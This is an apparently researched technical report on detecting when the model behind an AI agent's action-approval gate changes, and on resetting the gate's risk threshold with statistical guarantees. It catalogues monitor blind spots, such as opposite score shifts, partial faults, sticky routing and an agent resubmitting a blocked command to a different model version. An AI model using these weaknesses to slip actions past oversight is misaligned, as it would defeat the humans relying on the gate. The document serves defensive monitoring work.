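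Stability Monitor, a system from the company Project VAIL, detects changes without border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how it sends 800 requests for replies of a few tokens each, turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the results with a baseline. In tests with hourly checks, the system took one check to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision, and 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

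### A changed model and a changed decision

All of these tests detect that a model has changed, but they don't show whether its risk decisions have changed. A different probability for the token after "x" doesn't show whether a command that used to score 50 now scores 40. Parasail's move to other hardware set off an alarm, though it may not have affected any customer's results.

The tests can also miss a change that matters to a gate. If a provider tightens a safety classifier for requests about biology or hacking, the scoring model might start refusing to rate the most alarming commands while its reply to "x" stays the same. A first-token test could miss a change that affects only the later part of a reply, which is where the score appears in many gates.

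Some tests are designed to ignore minor changes. *KBF* (2026), which checks whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises, compares a model's most likely answers because different hardware or serving software rarely changes them. Model Equality Testing is more sensitive to such differences. That sensitivity is a nuisance when checking a model's identity, but it is useful to a company whose approval gate could be affected by a host's new software.

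Chauvin and colleagues intend log-probability tracking to run frequently and prompt a fuller investigation when it detects a change. For an approval gate, that investigation would mean testing the scores themselves.

### An anchor set near the threshold

To test the scores, the company can keep an anchor set of actions and send them regularly through the scoring prompt its gate uses. Actions that normally score close to 45 are the most informative, because those are the decisions a small shift would change. As in Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor, the company compares each item's new score with its old one. The number of actions needed is approximately

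n ≈ ((z_α + z_β) × s / d)²

- d is the smallest average shift the company wants to detect.
- s is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores.
- z_α depends on the false-alarm rate of the test. It is 2.58 for a two-sided test with a 1% error rate.
- z_β depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a shift of size d. It is 1.28 for 90% power.

To detect a 5-point shift when the changes have a standard deviation of 10, the company needs ((2.58 + 1.28) × 10 / 5)², or about 60 actions. An 8-point shift takes about 24, and a 2-point shift takes about 370.

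The company can reduce s by averaging many baseline scores for each action. Suppose repeated scores for one action have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the baseline and new scores each come from a single call, this noise alone gives their differences a standard deviation of 8.5. Averaging the baseline scores removes nearly half of that noise variance, reducing s from 10 to 8 and the number of actions needed from 60 to about 39. The company pays for the extra baseline calls only once. Scoring each action four times in both periods would reduce the number of actions to about 28 but require 112 calls at every check.

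A careful baseline also prevents false alarms caused by choosing anchor actions from their scores on a single run. In the worked gate, safe actions have an average score of 25 and a standard deviation of 12. If noise between runs has a standard deviation of 6, safe actions that scored 45 on one run would average only 40 on the next, with no change in the model, because many of them reached 45 partly by luck. The company should therefore choose anchors by their average over several runs. The noise can be considerable. When Zhang and Yang had unchanged models score the same research proposals twice, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of between 0.68 and 0.82 for most models and only 0.34 for the older Mistral.

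Opposite shifts can also partly cancel out in an average. The previous section described an update that raised the scores of file commands by 4 points and lowered those of network requests by 8. With 30 anchors of each type, the overall average would fall by 2 points, and the 60-action test would detect this only about 11% of the time. Testing each type separately, with an error rate of 0.5% for each, would give the company a 94% chance of detecting the fall in the network scores.

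*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running a fixed set like this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change, and periodically in between, such as every quarter. Quarterly checks may suit a research project, but they are too infrequent for a gate. A change at a random time would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average, and the gate in the worked example would let about 270 extra dangerous actions run in that time. Daily checks of 60 actions would add only 6% to the scoring calls of a gate that handles 1,000 actions a day.

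A fixed set becomes less representative as the agent's work changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people label about 300 fresh items every week. The sample covers each decision its judge can make and is weighted towards newer products. At least three people rate the items, and the level of disagreement among them sets the standard for the judge. Fresh labels can reveal new kinds of mistakes that an old anchor set doesn't contain, but they cost far more than rescoring. For an approval gate, the sample would also need to include actions that ran without review as well as those sent to a human.

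### Live escalation rates

A company can monitor its escalation rate without making any extra calls. Nesen and colleagues similarly monitor the scores from the system that rates Target's product recommendations. Every four hours, their monitor compares the average score and the share of low scores with the past week's. A drop of 1.5 points on the 10-point scale, or a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of low scores, triggers a warning. A separate check compares the past week with the past month to catch slow declines that the weekly baseline would absorb. The researchers chose these limits by judgement and haven't yet measured how quickly the checks detect a change or how often they raise false alarms.

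Limits like these would be useless for the gate in the worked example. It escalates only 9.1% of its actions, so its rate could not fall by 15 points even if it stopped escalating altogether. The 8-point fall in scores would reduce daily escalations from 91 to 49. If actions were independent, the daily count would normally vary by only about 9, and the company would notice the drop within a day. But an agent's actions are related, because it may spend a morning reading files and an afternoon changing a database. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors should allow for this dependence by looking for changes in what tends to follow earlier events.

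The more serious problem is that the rate depends on both the scoring model and the actions. Escalations could halve because the scoring model became more lenient or because the engineers gave the agent safer work. They could also stay level while decisions change, as in the example with file commands and network requests. Nesen and colleagues acknowledge that their history-based check can't distinguish a change in the scoring model from a change elsewhere in the system, and they intend it to complement rescoring a fixed set.

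### Separating a changed judge from changed actions

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that uses a strong language model to judge the quality of its product's answers. When the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. To find out which, the company sets aside 200 human-rated answers as anchors before monitoring starts. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

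The live scores and the anchors can each set off an alarm. Under Li's rule, an alarm from the live scores alone points to a problem with the product, and one from the anchors alone points to the judge. If both set off alarms, the rule points to the judge, provided that the anchor alarm comes first or follows the live-score alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. A gate could use the same rule, with the scoring model as the judge and the acting model's commands as the product.

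Constant checking creates a statistical problem of its own. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about four false alarms a year if the company ran it every day, and it would have a 97% chance of raising at least one if the results were independent. Li avoids this with a method that works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets before each anchor that the gap between the judge's score and the human rating will differ from its original average. The bettor's wealth after n anchors is

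W = (1 + λ₁(q − g₁)) × (1 + λ₂(q − g₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(q − gₙ))

Here q is the original average gap, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and each g is a new gap. The stake λ depends only on earlier results. This bettor gains when the judge becomes stricter, and another bets in the opposite direction. If q is 0.50, the new gap is 0.40 and the stake is 1, the bettor's wealth grows by 10%. After 49 such results in a row, the bettor's wealth would pass $100.

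If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the bettor can't make money on average. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of ever reaching $100 to 1%, and the company can check after every anchor without increasing that risk. Li runs ten bettors, one in each direction for each of five rating criteria, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 10%. A gate with a single score would need only two bettors, and it could keep the total at 1% by raising an alarm only when one of them reaches $200.

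Li tested the design on human-rated answers and summaries. Each run contained 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The table shows the results with a guard window of 300 items for the stricter prompt. Half of those runs also included a real decline in the product.

| Test | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed: false alarms about the judge | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 runs |
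| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro: change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay after the replacement | 498 items | 555 items |
| Judge received a stricter prompt: judge blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Median delay after the stricter prompt | 370 items | 205 items |

Other tests did worse on the same anchor data. An ordinary statistical test, repeated on a rolling window, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs for answers and 67% for summaries when the model had not changed. A traditional change detector kept false alarms under control but detected the switch to Flash in only 8% of runs for answers and 40% for summaries.

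Li never saw the product wrongly blamed after the switch to Flash, partly because Flash scored more leniently and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test because it made the product seem worse. In that case, the number of anchors mattered a great deal. In a related test with an artificial drop in scores, Li used only 50 anchors, rescored one after every twentieth item and shortened the guard window to 50. The rule wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers, because the live scores triggered an alarm long before the anchors did.

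When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule is designed to attribute the alarm to the judge, because scores from a changed judge can't be used to tell whether the product has declined. An alarm about the judge therefore doesn't rule out a decline in the product, and a company that uses the rule for a gate should also check the acting model's recent commands when it responds to the alarm. Li's anchors form a single pool, so the design is less sensitive to a change that affects only one subject, such as a scoring model that has become more lenient only about network requests.

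A company could detect the change by comparing new scores with either human ratings or stored scores from the old model. Using stored scores would let it start monitoring before its engineers have labelled anything, but it would need labels to decide whether the new scores are better or worse.

### Gradual rollouts and partial faults

The costs below for log-probability tracking, border inputs and Model Equality Testing are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The costs for anchors are based on Li's figure of about $0.0016 per call and assume 1,000 live actions a day. A scoring model that reasons at length would cost more.

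| Method | Cost | Delay | Access needed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response identifiers | Free | None, if the identifier changes | An API that returns them | Faults behind a correct name |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | 10 to 24 hours | Log probabilities | Slow rollouts, if it compares only adjacent days; changes limited to certain subjects |
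| Border inputs | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | An hour, or several days if the change must persist | Text at temperature 0, with a visible first token | Faults in a small share of requests; changes limited to certain subjects |
| Model Equality Testing | $146 a year for one round an hour | About 10 hours | Text | Small changes; early stages of a rollout |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short requests per check | One check for most changes, 18 for a small one | Text | Hosts whose hardware varies constantly |
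| Daily set of 60 anchors | About $34 a year | Up to a day | The gate's scoring prompt | Opposite shifts; early stages of a rollout |
| Live escalation rates | Free | A day or more | The gate's logs | Changed actions that look like a changed model; opposite shifts |
| One anchor per five live actions | About $114 a year | 5 to 13 hours in Li's tests | The gate's scoring prompt | Changes limited to one type of action; faults in a small share of requests |

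Gradual rollouts are hard to detect because the average score shifts only slightly at first. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a version that scores 8 points lower, the average falls by 0.8 points, and a paired test would need about 2,500 actions to detect that drop reliably. Comparing each day's scores with the original baseline will eventually show the whole shift, but the difference from one day to the next might never be large enough to detect.

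Partial faults can stay at that early stage. In its worst hour, the August 2025 fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If it had lowered the scores of affected requests by 10 points, a check of 60 anchors during that hour would have had about an 8% chance of detecting it. The company could improve its chances by scoring each anchor several times and looking for two separate groups of scores instead of comparing averages.

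Sticky routing makes this harder, because an agent's requests might keep going to a faulty server while the company's test requests go to a healthy one. The company should send its anchors through the same account, region and settings as its live requests. It should also mix them with live traffic, as Li does, instead of running them from a separate monitoring program at night.

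## Setting the threshold again after a change

Once a company learns that its scoring model has changed, it no longer knows how many mistakes its gate makes at the old threshold of 45. It has to decide how the gate should work in the meantime, then choose a new threshold with the data it has.

### Between the alarm and the new threshold

The best stopgap is to return to the old scoring model, if the provider still serves it under its own name. Otherwise the company can escalate more actions, rely on fixed rules that don't use a score, or suspend the agent.

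The company can escalate more actions by lowering the threshold far enough to cover the largest fall in scores it thinks plausible. In the worked example, an 8-point fall raises the number of dangerous actions that run unreviewed each day from 4.6 to 10.6. If the company doesn't know the size of the fall and lowers the threshold to 30, that number drops to 1.8, but daily escalations rise from 49 to 181. With a single reviewer who tires after 100 reviews, as in Turan's simulation, about 15 dangerous actions would run, more than if the company had left the threshold alone, so it would need a second reviewer. If the company escalated every action, the decision would no longer depend on the scoring model, but at two minutes per review the work would take 33 hours a day.

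Fixed rules stay the same when a provider changes its model. A rule might send every deletion outside the project folder to a human, whatever its score. Hossain and colleagues compared nine such rules with their full agent monitor, which adds a learned risk score. On synthetic plans, the rules alone separated safe from unsafe plans as well as the full monitor did. But they chose correctly between allowing a plan, blocking it, asking for confirmation and asking for a revision only 37% of the time, compared with 64% for the full monitor. Both versions did poorly on a public benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, because the rules and the score are both based on a plan's structure, not its purpose. A cautious company could therefore let only a short list of read-only commands run and escalate the rest. The number of escalations would depend on how much of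 the agent's work the list covers.

The strictest option is to suspend the agent, which *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes as a rule for financial institutions. When the provider changes the model version, the institution suspends the affected agent at once, discards the baseline it used to monitor the agent's reasoning, and builds a new one. The agent returns only after passing a full set of tests, and the institution can't waive this for agents in the two highest risk tiers. The new baseline needs 500 samples of reasoning for the highest tier, 200 for the next and 50 for the lowest, and people must check at least a tenth of the samples.

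This rule prevents an agent from acting under an untested model, but the agent does no work while it is suspended. The institution also has to notice the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest checking the version every hour for the riskiest agents, but this wouldn't reveal a change behind an unchanged name. They tested their framework only in a simulation of 17 invented agents, and they simulated a failed behavioural test, not a version change. There is no evidence yet of how long such suspensions last or what losses they cause. Suspension makes most sense where a single action missed by the gate could do serious harm and no reviewer is available.

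Rewording the scoring prompt is unlikely to restore the old decisions. Guo tried three changes to the instructions given to two Claude Opus versions, and the gap between their acceptance rates stayed between 43 and 79 percentage points.

### Matching percentiles on unlabelled actions

The least demanding way to choose a new threshold needs no labels. The company keeps the share of actions it escalates the same:

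t′ = Q(1 − e)

Here e is the old escalation rate, t′ is the new threshold and Q(p) is the score below which a share p of the new scores fall.

Suppose the replacement model rates every action in the worked example 8 points lower. The old gate escalated 9.1% of actions. The company sorts the new model's scores, finds that 9.1% of them are 37 or higher, and sets the threshold at 37, so every action gets the same decision as before. A threshold estimated from 1,000 independent actions would usually be within about 2 points of the correct one, and a threshold estimated from 5,000 would usually be within about 1 point.

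A company can also build this step into the score itself. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) deals with forecasting models whose score scale drifts with each retraining. It replaces each raw score with the share of the same model's recent validation scores that are no higher. A gate built this way would escalate anything above the 90.9th percentile, and after each change engineers would update the percentile table instead of the threshold.

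Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, matches scores on harmless examples only. Berlin works on security detectors at Cisco, where attacks change quickly and harmless traffic is fairly stable. After each retraining, a new curve converts raw scores so that a given threshold always has the same false-alarm rate. To estimate a false-alarm rate p to within a relative error r, the developer needs roughly

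n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

harmless examples. The worked gate has a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, so estimating it to within a quarter takes about 1,340 safe actions, and to within a tenth about 8,400. In a test on credit card transactions, the false-alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets, in relative terms, for targets between 10% and 0.1%. Berlin stresses that this doesn't measure detection. A new model could keep the promised false-alarm rate and catch far fewer attacks, so the developer has to check that separately.

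When a language model's scores cluster on a few values, there may be no threshold that gives the intended escalation rate. If 4% of actions score above 40 and another 12% score exactly 40, the gate can escalate 4% or 16% of actions, but not 9.1%.

Percentile matching also assumes that the actions are the same kind as before and that the new model ranks them in the same order. Suppose the company replaces its acting model at the same time, and the new agent proposes 150 dangerous actions a day instead of 50. Keeping the escalation rate at 9.1% would put the threshold at 53 and let about 60 dangerous actions run each day, compared with about 14 at a threshold of 37.

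A change in the ranking is harder to notice. The earlier update that moved file commands and network requests in opposite directions left total escalations at 91, so percentile matching would keep the threshold at 45 and correct none of the changed decisions. *Lev-3B* (2026) reports a similar limit for a model that finds anomalies in computer logs. Adjusting the model's threshold to a new system's unlabelled scores changed how many log sessions it flagged, but didn't correct the mismatch between what counted as an anomaly in the two systems.

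### Scoring stored actions with both versions

A company can detect a change in the ranking by having both versions score the same actions. It calculates D, the share of changed decisions, for each possible new threshold t′:

D(t′) = the share of actions for which "old score ≥ t" and "new score ≥ t′" disagree

The company then chooses the t′ with the lowest D, or the lowest weighted total if it counts an action that newly runs as worse than one that newly goes to a human. After the uniform 8-point fall, a threshold of 37 brings D to zero. After the file and network update, no single threshold does, but an engineer can easily see the pattern by sorting the changed decisions by type, and the company can then use the separate thresholds of 49 and 37.

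In practice D never reaches zero, because the scores are noisy. If repeated scores for one action have a standard deviation of 6 points, two runs of the unchanged old model would disagree on more than 5% of the gate's decisions in the worked example. That disagreement is the floor for D, and averaging several scores for each action lowers it.

For this method, the gate must have logged each full scoring prompt, including the context, instructions and settings as well as the command, because the new model has to receive exactly the same text. If the gate also logged the old scores, the company can compare the two versions even after the provider has withdrawn the old one. Otherwise, the company needs a period when both versions are available. An overlap also lets it compare them on this week's actions, which may differ from last year's.

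The comparison treats the old gate's decisions as correct, so the threshold with the lowest D also reproduces the old gate's mistakes. If the new model recognises a disguised command that the old one missed, the improvement counts as a disagreement. Labels are needed to tell whether a changed decision is better or worse.

### Fitting a map on labelled actions

With labelled actions, the company can estimate how likely an action with a given new score is to be dangerous. A logistic map, also called Platt scaling, assumes an S-shaped curve:

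p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

Software fits a and b to the labels. The company then uses the cost formula from the start to calculate the probability above which an action is worth escalating, and finds the score at which the curve reaches that probability. If a missed danger is as bad as 14 false alarms, the probability is 1/15, or 6.7%.

For the replacement model in the example, a very large labelled sample would give a curve with a ≈ −11.2 and b ≈ 0.233. The curve reaches 6.7% at a score of 36.7, so the company would set the threshold at 37 again. With 1,000 randomly chosen labelled actions, the standard error of this threshold would be a little over 1 point. With 100 actions, only about five of them dangerous, it would be around 4 points or more.

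An isotonic map can take any shape in which the estimated danger never falls as the score rises. Where the labels break that rule, it averages the labels of neighbouring actions. For example, suppose six labelled actions have scores of 20, 28, 34, 36, 40 and 47, and only those at 34 and 47 are dangerous. The map gives the first two a probability of 0, the next three a probability of one third, and the last a probability of 1. The gate would start escalating at 34, or at 47 if a reviewer changed the label of the action at 34 to safe.

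That sensitivity makes isotonic maps risky with few labels. Hossain and colleagues tried both kinds on 60 examples and chose the logistic map, even though the isotonic one did slightly better on one of their measures of error. With essay grades, Sunkavalli found that matching the percentiles of model scores to those of human scores, another very flexible correction, left a typical error of 178 points, compared with 160 after simply adding a constant. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also fits model scores to human ones by percentile, using a small set of labelled items, and evaluates the result partly by how closely the two distributions agree. That agreement isn't enough for a gate, because two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still disagree about individual actions.

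Both kinds of map give the wrong probabilities if dangerous actions are more or less common in the labelled set than in daily use. If half of the labelled actions are dangerous, compared with 5% in daily use, the company can correct this by adding the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.95, or −2.94, to a. Neither map can correct a change in the ranking, because both preserve the order of the new scores. Even with Zhang and Yang's curve between them, for instance, two GPT versions still differed on 19% of decisions.

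### Thresholds with a guarantee

A fitted curve gives a best guess. A company that has promised a customer or a regulator to miss no more than a certain share of dangerous actions may need a threshold that comes with a known chance of being wrong. Learn Then Test, a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021), provides one. To limit the missed-danger rate, the company could apply it like this:

1. The company chooses the highest missed-danger rate it will accept, α, and the chance of error it will tolerate, δ.
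2. It lists the possible thresholds from the most cautious to the most permissive, before it looks at the labelled data.
3. For each threshold in turn, it counts how many of its n labelled dangerous actions score below it. Call this number k.
4. It calculates how likely k or fewer misses would be if the true rate were α.
5. If this probability is no higher than δ, the threshold passes and the company tries the next one. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the last threshold that passed.

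The probability in the fourth step is

p = Σ (n choose i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

If no threshold passes, the procedure returns nothing, and the gate has to keep escalating everything. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this kind of control holds however badly the underlying model fits the data. A bad scoring model only makes the certified threshold more cautious.

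Suppose the company in the example wants to be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of dangerous actions. The threshold of 37 meets that limit, with a true missed-danger rate of 9.1%, but the company doesn't know the true rate. The table shows the threshold it could typically certify.

| Labelled dangerous actions | Misses allowed | Typical certified threshold | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
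| Fewer than 29 | None possible | None | 950, if the gate escalates everything |
| 29 | 0 | 27 | 192 |
| 100 | 4 | 31 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 36 | 54 |

At a threshold of 37, the gate would raise 45 false alarms a day. The difference arises because the company has few labels. It would need about 3,000 dangerous examples to have a 50% chance of certifying 37.

### How many labels safety needs

When a threshold misses none of the labelled dangerous actions, the formula becomes simple. The chance of seeing no misses among n actions is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the company needs

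n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Missed-danger rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Dangerous actions needed, with no misses | With one miss | Random actions to label, if 5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |

The last column assumes no misses. Even if Anthropic's gate had caught all 52 real dangerous actions, the sample would have been too small to support a miss rate below 5%.

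These counts assume that each action is drawn independently from the dangerous actions the agent really proposes. Fifty-nine variations on deleting one folder would provide little evidence about network requests. Invented attacks can fill gaps, but the guarantee then applies to those attacks and not necessarily to the agent's real actions.

The labelled set has to include a random sample of actions that ran without review. Reviewers have already judged every action that the old gate escalated, but using only those labels leaves out all the dangerous actions that the old gate missed. In the example, every action that the old model scored at 45 or above scores at least 37 with the new one, so a threshold of 37 would seem to miss no dangerous actions, when it actually misses 9.1% of them.

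### A test of three ways to choose a threshold

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared Learn Then Test with two simpler rules. System One models return a decision score instead of free text, and some developers advertise these scores as well-calibrated probabilities. The comparison covered six datasets, including harmful prompts, attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, recorded agent runs and search results. It tested 47 pairs of model and dataset at six risk limits each, for a total of 282 settings.

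The "naive" rule treats the score as a true probability, so a 10% limit gives a threshold of 0.10. The "empirical" rule picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that stayed within the limit on labelled data.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Share over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
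| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The empirical rule goes over the limit so often because it pushes the threshold as far as the labelled data allow, so on new data the result is about as likely to fall just above the limit as just below it. The naive rule failed less often but by much more, in one case by 73 points. Learn Then Test's 7.8% is within the 10% chance of error that Messoudi and Mansar allowed.

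However, Learn Then Test certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. With a 5% limit, it certified one for only 10 of the 47 pairs. On the recorded agent runs, the data closest to an approval gate, it certified a threshold for three of seven models at a limit of 15%. The models judged those runs from shortened records after the runs had ended, whereas a gate has to decide before an action executes.

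Messoudi and Mansar also limited a different risk from the missed-danger rate, namely the share of dangerous items among those the system allowed. Between 44% and 67% of the items in their test data were harmful or relevant, so this share could be high. In the worked gate, only 5% of actions are dangerous, so a 5% limit of this kind would let the company run everything unreviewed. A company that borrows the method has to decide which of the two rates to limit.

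### Conformal risk control and agents under drift

Conformal risk control asks for less certainty and therefore needs fewer labels. Applied to the missed-danger rate, it chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 labelled dangerous actions and a limit of 10%, the company can accept nine misses, compared with four under Learn Then Test. The typical threshold in the example is 37, with 45 false alarms a day. But the guarantee covers only the average over many recalibrations. For any single recalibration, the probability that the true missed-danger rate is above 10% can be as high as 45%. Learn Then Test is the better choice for a company that recalibrates once or twice a year and has to keep using the threshold it gets.

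Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to whole agent runs. Their method scores every step of a run for risk and combines the scores:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T)

Three steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a run score of 0.27, so several small risks can add up to trigger an intervention. The method accepts a run if its score is below a calibrated limit. Otherwise, it stops the run, has the agent try again or calls a human. The risk it controls is the number of accepted runs that turn out to have failed, as a share of all runs.

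In a simulation where retrieval and tools became less reliable partway through, a method that judged only the final answer accepted failed runs 10.4% of the time after the change, above the 8% limit. ToolChain-CRC accepted them 0.6% of the time. It also intervened in more runs, 68% compared with 57%, and in a harder test it intervened in 85%, which would make an agent of little use. Most of the benefit came from scoring whole runs, since a version without drift adjustment accepted failed runs only 1.3% of the time.

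The guarantee assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within a run may depend on each other. For drift, Opoku and Banahene offer a weaker result, which assumes that runs with similar measured features have similar risks and adds a margin that grows with the distance between old and new runs. In their own check, the median margin after the change was 0.675, compared with a limit of 0.08, although the measured risk was only 0.003. A bound that loose can't justify continuing to run an agent. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a reason to collect new runs or involve a human.

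Replacing the scoring model breaks the assumptions of both methods. The guarantee from Learn Then Test applies to a fixed scoring model, and conformal risk control requires past and future scores to come from the same source. The company can reuse its old labels by having the new model score the same actions. But those actions came from an earlier period, and the company may have chosen many of them because they were difficult for the old model. So it still needs new labels for current actions, particularly where the two models disagree.

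*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which tested certified thresholds for small decision models on shifted data, recommends certifying ordinary and shifted data separately and using the stricter threshold. For the file and network update, that would mean using 37 for both types of command. This would restore the old decisions on network requests but raise daily false alarms from 45 to about 143. Separate thresholds would be better if the gate can reliably tell the two types apart.

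### A planned migration within 60 days

A retirement notice gives the company time to do these steps in order. Several providers promise 60 days' notice, and the schedule below fits that period for a gate that handles 1,000 actions a day.

| Days | Work | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Score stored actions with both versions, each at least twice | The new scores are spread out and separate safe from dangerous |
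| 6–30 | Score live actions with both versions, while the old one decides | The gate has logged complete prompts and both scores |
| 11–35 | Review changed decisions and label a random sample | The sample contains enough dangerous actions for the chosen limit |
| 36–38 | Choose the new threshold | It meets the limit, or the company accepts more escalations |
| 39–52 | Switch gradually | Escalations and reviewers' verdicts match the forecast |
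| 53–60 | Keep the old version in reserve | |

The prompt should stay the same until the new threshold is in place. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), advises engineers to change the model first and the prompt later, and to test after each step. If both change together, nobody can tell which one changed the scores. However, a prompt tuned for the old model may work badly with the new one, as Target found with GPT-5. In that case the company has to reword the prompt and set the threshold again, which is another reason to start on the first day.

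Scoring live actions twice for 25 days takes 25,000 extra calls, or about $40 at the price Li reported, but labelling costs more. In the example, noise alone would make the two versions disagree on roughly 55 actions a day even with the new threshold at 37. The old version escalated about half of these, so a human has already judged them. It let the other half run, but the new version would escalate them. Reviewers should look at those first because they may include dangerous actions that the old gate missed. At two minutes each, a random sample of 1,180 actions takes another 39 hours, and a sample of 5,980 takes about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. A company that wants to support a rate below 1% therefore can't wait until day 30 to start labelling.

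During the gradual switch, each version needs its own threshold. The company might move 10% of agent sessions to the new version, then half, then all of them. Assigning whole sessions is safer than assigning single actions, which would let an agent propose a blocked command again and have the other version score it. For the first few days, the gate could also require both versions to allow an action before it runs. In the example, this would add about 27 escalations a day.

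The company should save the old version's scores on the labelled set before that version disappears, since it will need them if somebody later questions the new threshold. Badagi and colleagues recommend that a company be able to retrieve the model version, the prompt version and the latest test results behind any output. For a gate, one record should hold the threshold, the model version it applies to, the prompt, the settings, the labelled set and the date. The gate can then look up the threshold by the model name in each response. If no threshold is on record for that name, the gate escalates the action.
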